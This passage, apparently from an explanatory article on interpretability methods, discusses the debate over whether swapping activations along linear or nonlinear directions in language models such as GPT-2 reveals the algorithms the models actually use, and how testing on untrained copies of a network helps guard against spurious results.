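Swapping only neuron 1 doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on it, and neither does swapping only neuron 2, because it is 0 for both inputs. Swapping both neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and still leaves the output at 1.

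MLP neurons are particularly vulnerable because many directions in their activations don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, using a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. Swapping one learned direction in an MLP layer's activations changed the model's preference considerably, but swapping all of the layer's activations did not. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output.

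Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion in a reply, arguing that some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how the researchers trained and tested the directions. Both sides may be partly right. A direction with an ineffective part isn't necessarily wrong, since a network can store a variable in more places than it reads from. But if the effective part does nothing when swapped alone, as in the three-neuron example, the swap doesn't show how the model normally works.

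### Nonlinear maps that fit any algorithm

Swapping along straight directions can't isolate a variable that the model represents nonlinearly. A researcher could instead train an invertible nonlinear map f that turns the activations into new coordinates, swap one of those, and convert the result back:

x′ = f⁻¹(f(x) with one coordinate taken from f(x_source))

Even if the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, the network may not implement that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments with the same kind of task that Makelov and colleagues used, such maps reached 100 percent accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

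If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can succeed by computing the answer itself. It can identify both inputs, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Mutual information has the same problem when the decoder is unlimited.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. The obvious restriction, allowing only linear maps, has some basis in the architecture because later layers read the residual stream through weighted sums. But those layers also apply nonlinearities afterward, so a model could use a variable that no linear swap isolates.

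Researchers can still make the test more demanding by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and testing both maps on new inputs. If the swap works equally well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what the model learned.
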